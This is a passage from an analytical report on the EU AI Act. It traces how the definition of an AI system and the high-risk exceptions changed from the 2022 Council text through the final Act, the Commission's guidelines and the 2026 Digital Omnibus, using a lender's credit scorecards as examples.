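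The exclusion therefore depends on what a system is used for. The Act does not apply when a contractor runs face recognition for an intelligence service, but it does apply if the police then use the same system in an ordinary criminal investigation. The scope of the exclusion depends largely on what a government chooses to call national security, which is each member state's sole responsibility under the text.

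The Act still covered police and border authorities, but with lighter duties. The October draft exempted high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control and critical infrastructure from registration in the EU database. It also extended an exception to the rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. Police and immigration authorities could skip this check where it was disproportionate under EU or national law.

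The presidency justified its changes for law enforcement partly by the need to keep sensitive operational data confidential, since a public entry describing a police tool might help suspects avoid it. The draft exempted law enforcement authorities from registering at all, although a register open only to supervisors would have protected the same data. Many other public bodies now had to register as users of high-risk systems, which made their use of these systems more transparent than under the 2021 proposal.

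### The agreement of 18 November and 6 December

The Czech drafts met little vocal opposition from early on. Biometric Update reported that the Netherlands was the only vocal opponent at the meeting on the July text, objecting that the new definition was not concrete enough.

The ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send the text to ministers. The ministers responsible for telecommunications adopted the general approach on 6 December, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation* confirms. Some accounts mistakenly date the Council's adoption to 18 November. Unanimity was more than the presidency needed, since the Council decides on laws of this kind by qualified majority. It does not prove that every government liked every article. Estonia, for example, had asked for an explicit list in place of the accessory test only six weeks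 earlier.

Between the two dates, BusinessEurope, a confederation of national employers' federations, praised the narrower definition and congratulated the Council on avoiding a "blanket classification" of high-risk systems (BusinessEurope, 2022). But in its view, Annex III was still too broad and lacked a clear method for identifying a high-risk system, and many of the high-risk categories overlapped with product safety laws. The accessory test did not reassure it, because companies would have to wait for the implementing act to learn what the test meant.

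Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, defended the result in a press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). He called it a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation and the uptake of AI while fully respecting citizens' fundamental rights. Estonia wanted firmer protection and BusinessEurope wanted fewer duties, but both complained that the accessory test left companies unable to tell from the law itself which systems were high-risk. Balancing innovation and rights does not resolve that uncertainty, and the Council entered negotiations with Parliament with the question still open.

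## The trilogue, the final Act and its application, 2023 to 2026

The Parliament settled its position in June 2023. Its definition of an AI system, modelled on the OECD's, named no techniques. According to *EU AI Act* (2023), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the definition covered any "machine-based system" designed to work with varying degrees of autonomy. The system had to be able to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that affect its physical or virtual surroundings, and its objectives could be explicit or implicit.

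The word "infers" had kept the payroll program out of the Council's definition. The Parliament's text lacked that word, and nothing else in its article clearly excluded such a program. But the Parliament's definition would not need updating when a new technique appeared. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a digital rights organisation's newsletter, thought both texts were vague enough to create "dangerous loopholes".

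Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023 and asked the other governments for their views before the next trilogue. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* lists the options on the definition: move towards the Parliament's version, keep the Council's text, or wait for the OECD. Spain considered the Parliament's version too broad. Other governments agreed and wanted to keep the 2022 wording, as Ceraulo and Reis reported, but support was growing for postponing the subject until September because the OECD was reviewing its own definition.

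In November 2023 the OECD published its revised definition, which described an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the Act in December, and the final Article 3(1) follows the OECD's new text almost word for word. The article keeps inference as a condition, as the Council wanted, and names no techniques, as the Parliament wanted.

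### The final definition against the Czech text

| Element | Council text, December 2022 | Final Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Autonomy | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change during use | Not mentioned | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | "a given set of objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
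| Input | "machine and/or human-provided data and inputs" | "the input it receives" |
| Inference | Infers how to achieve the objectives | Infers "how to generate outputs" |
| Techniques | Machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | None |
| Outputs | Content (with "generative AI systems" in brackets), predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
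| Effect | Outputs influence the environment | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" |

Several of these changes make little difference. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that never changes after its release can still be an AI system. Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence" from human involvement, and the payroll program still meets that description.

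The more important change concerns the techniques. Machine learning approaches and logic- and knowledge-based approaches moved from the definition to recital 12, which says that the techniques enabling inference "include" them. A system using a new technique that fits neither category can therefore still count as AI without a new law, which answers the main objection to the Czech option. But the final recital also dropped the long lists in the Czech recitals, so it no longer mentions logistic regression or expert systems. A lender that wants to know whether its credit scorecard counts as an AI system has less guidance than it would have had under the 2022 text.

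The exclusion of systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" survived in recital 12. Slovenia's phrase "learning, reasoning or modelling" also survived there and now describes how inference goes beyond basic data processing. Neither Parliament nor Council settled how the exclusion applies to expert systems, whose rules people usually write.

The Council's text would have let the Commission specify techniques by implementing act, subject to a vote of national representatives. The final Act dropped this power, and Article 96 instead requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the definition. The guidelines need no such vote, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since July 2026 the Commission has also had to involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, when it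 writes them.

### From "purely accessory" to four exceptions

The Parliament also proposed its own test for which listed uses should escape the high-risk duties. Each provider would assess whether its system posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system did not would notify an authority, which could object and punish a wrong classification. When Spain sounded out governments, a majority defended the Council's "purely accessory" test, according to Ceraulo and Reis. Others were interested in the Parliament's approach if it dropped the notification step or added mandatory criteria. Agence Europe reported a possible compromise in which companies would assess their systems against clear and binding risk criteria.

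The final Article 6(3) is close to that middle way. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a table with the same columns for every applicant.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a completed report.
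- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment. A tool might flag that an examiner marked one class unusually harshly.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing a file before an official reads it.

None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The tool that ranks 400 job applicants is therefore high-risk even if the recruiter reads every application first. In its 2022 recital, the Council had said only that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory.

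The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026, confirm that a provider cannot avoid the duties merely by requiring a person to be involved. Human involvement matters only as evidence for one of the conditions, for example that the system's task is preparatory. The compliance company Enzai points out that the Commission also reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. If a provider splits a tool into harmless-looking modules that together shape a decision, the draft treats them as one system.

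Estonia objected in 2022 that a provider could allow only accessory use in its contracts and ignore what customers did. The European Commission's draft partly addresses this, because a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote them. The provider still assesses its own system, but it must document the assessment before selling the system, register the system in the EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

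The Commission can change the four conditions only by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months. This gives Parliament a veto it would not have had under the Council's text.

### The final list of uses

The final Act did not restore any of the three high-risk uses that the Council deleted in 2022. Annex III has no entry for police detection of deepfakes or for crime analytics, and its entry on identifying people in migration and border control expressly excludes the verification of travel documents.

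Biometric categorisation, which the Council's text had left out, and emotion recognition each have their own entry in the final Act. The Act also keeps both of the Council's additions, digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. The Parliament secured an entry for systems meant to influence elections, but not the one it wanted for very large online platforms' recommender systems.

Small lenders lost their exemption, so the credit scoring entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" or establish their credit score, regardless of the firm's size (DLA Piper, 2026). The entry does not cover systems that assess only companies. According to the European Commission's draft, this is true even when the lender checks the finances of an owner who backs a company loan.

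### The Commission's guidelines on the definition

Banks had worried about the definition since the political agreement. In January 2024, the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* warned that unsettled details could disrupt credit scoring, because lenders mostly build their scores with simple statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees.

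The definition took effect on 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans, before the European Commission had published its guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments were still arguing about whether the Act should cover logistic regression. The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 6 February and formally adopted them on 29 July. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says that it and other financial lobby groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading.

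The European Commission's guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. Most software meets nearly all of them. For instance, a program that takes typed input and produces a result by itself is autonomous enough. Most cases therefore depend on inference. The Commission looks for inference mainly while developers are building the system, and a system that learned its rules from data can count even if it only applies them afterwards.

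On that reasoning alone, the scorecard with fitted weights would be an AI system, because software inferred its weights from past loans. But the guidelines then exclude four kinds of system whose capacity to infer is absent or too limited:

| Excluded kind | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers; an ordinary spreadsheet; a chart of sales trends |
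| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a fixed rule |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average |
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates satellite bandwidth |

The 2021 annex covered the sales trend line, and the Czech recitals arguably did too, but it now falls outside the definition. The route planner is harder to classify. It could be excluded as a classical heuristic or an optimisation method, but the guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that make software AI.

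The Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation or "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Read strictly, this excludes tools that speed up regression but not regression itself. However, the Commission gives as its reason that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and the financial industry reads the passage as excluding regression too. The Czech recital of 2022 had classed logistic regression as machine learning.

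The lender's hand-written scorecard is outside the Act because people alone defined its rules. The scorecard with fitted weights is also outside on the usual reading of the guidelines, though a court could decide otherwise. The rule base with an inference engine is probably an AI system, because the guidelines list inference engines and expert systems as AI techniques.

### The dispute over the boundary

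It is odd that the definition covers the rule base, in which people wrote every rule, but excludes the fitted scorecard, which carries the risk of hidden discrimination.

The reasoning behind the exclusion is also technically weak. Developers use optimisation to find a neural network's weights too, so optimisation cannot distinguish neural networks from logistic regression. The Commission suggests that long-established use may be a sign of basic data processing, but neural networks date from the 1950s, and a method's age does not reliably indicate how much harm it can do.

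The exclusion for simple prediction covers any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. A lender could therefore train an opaque neural network that predicts defaults no better than a simple average would, and argue that its poor performance keeps it outside the law.

The guidelines are inconsistent on expert systems too. They give early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. An output-based definition, which Boone prefers, would avoid these puzzles, since all three of the lender's programs produce a decision about a loan. But it would also revive the old complaint that the definition covers ordinary software.

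The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) makes the fullest case for leaving regression out. The committee, writing for about 2,500 financial and insurance companies, argues that a regression model has a fixed structure, that anyone can trace the effect of each variable, and that the same inputs always give the same result. Financial supervision already requires banks to document such models, test them regularly and have them independently reviewed. The committee argues that applying the AI Act as well would duplicate that work and draw supervisors away from riskier systems.

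The committee's strongest point is about duplication, because it applies whatever the technique is called. Its argument is less convincing as a reading of Article 3(1). The committee says regression lacks "adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable" inference, but regression weights come from data, and the Act does not require a system to be adaptive or opaque. If existing supervision is good enough, lawmakers could have removed credit scoring by banks from the high-risk list without affecting regression in hiring or policing.

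The committee accepts that regression can be part of an AI system. If a lender's software keeps generating new variables from customers' transactions and a logistic regression turns them into a score, the committee would look at the whole system and ask whether its adaptive parts materially shape the decision. This test is more precise than the Commission's text, but a regulator would have to examine the software closely to apply it.

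Some lawyers doubt that the grey area matters much. Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, complains that the guidelines "ask more questions than they answer", but adds that the Act's main duties apply to a narrow set of uses, for which the technology will often clearly be AI. That may be true of face recognition, but credit scoring is a counterexample. It is on the high-risk list and, by the banks' own account, mostly relies on simple statistics.

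### The Digital Omnibus and the position in December 2026

In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee reported "indications" that the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees the Act, might extend its reading of the definition to common statistical methods. It also said some national supervisors had trouble interpreting the text. A month later the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems still referred readers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system". According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026.

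The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and left Articles 3(1) and 6(3) unchanged. In Article 3, it changes the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions of smaller companies. Its additions to Article 6 concern only product safety. It simplifies the EU database entry for providers that use the Article 6(3) exceptions but still requires them to document their assessment.

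The Omnibus also created Annex XIV, a list of AI techniques that the Commission can amend by delegated act. The list sorts AI systems into types so that governments can record which types an outside inspection body is competent to assess. It does not define AI, but one of its categories covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation", so lawmakers evidently assumed that some such systems meet the definition. The revised Article 10 likewise sets data rules for high-risk AI systems that involve no training of models. Both provisions are binding law, unlike the guidelines, and both support counting the lender's rule base as an AI system.

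The biggest change for lenders was the delay to the high-risk duties. Those for uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the main reason. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

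The definition already matters because the bans have applied since February 2025. For high-risk systems, the new dates also extend a transitional rule. A private lender that puts a scorecard into service before 2 December 2027 will have no high-risk duties for it until its design changes significantly, even if the Court of Justice later rules that logistic regression is AI. Lenders refit their weights from time to time, so how long this exemption lasts will largely depend on whether new weights count as a significant design change.
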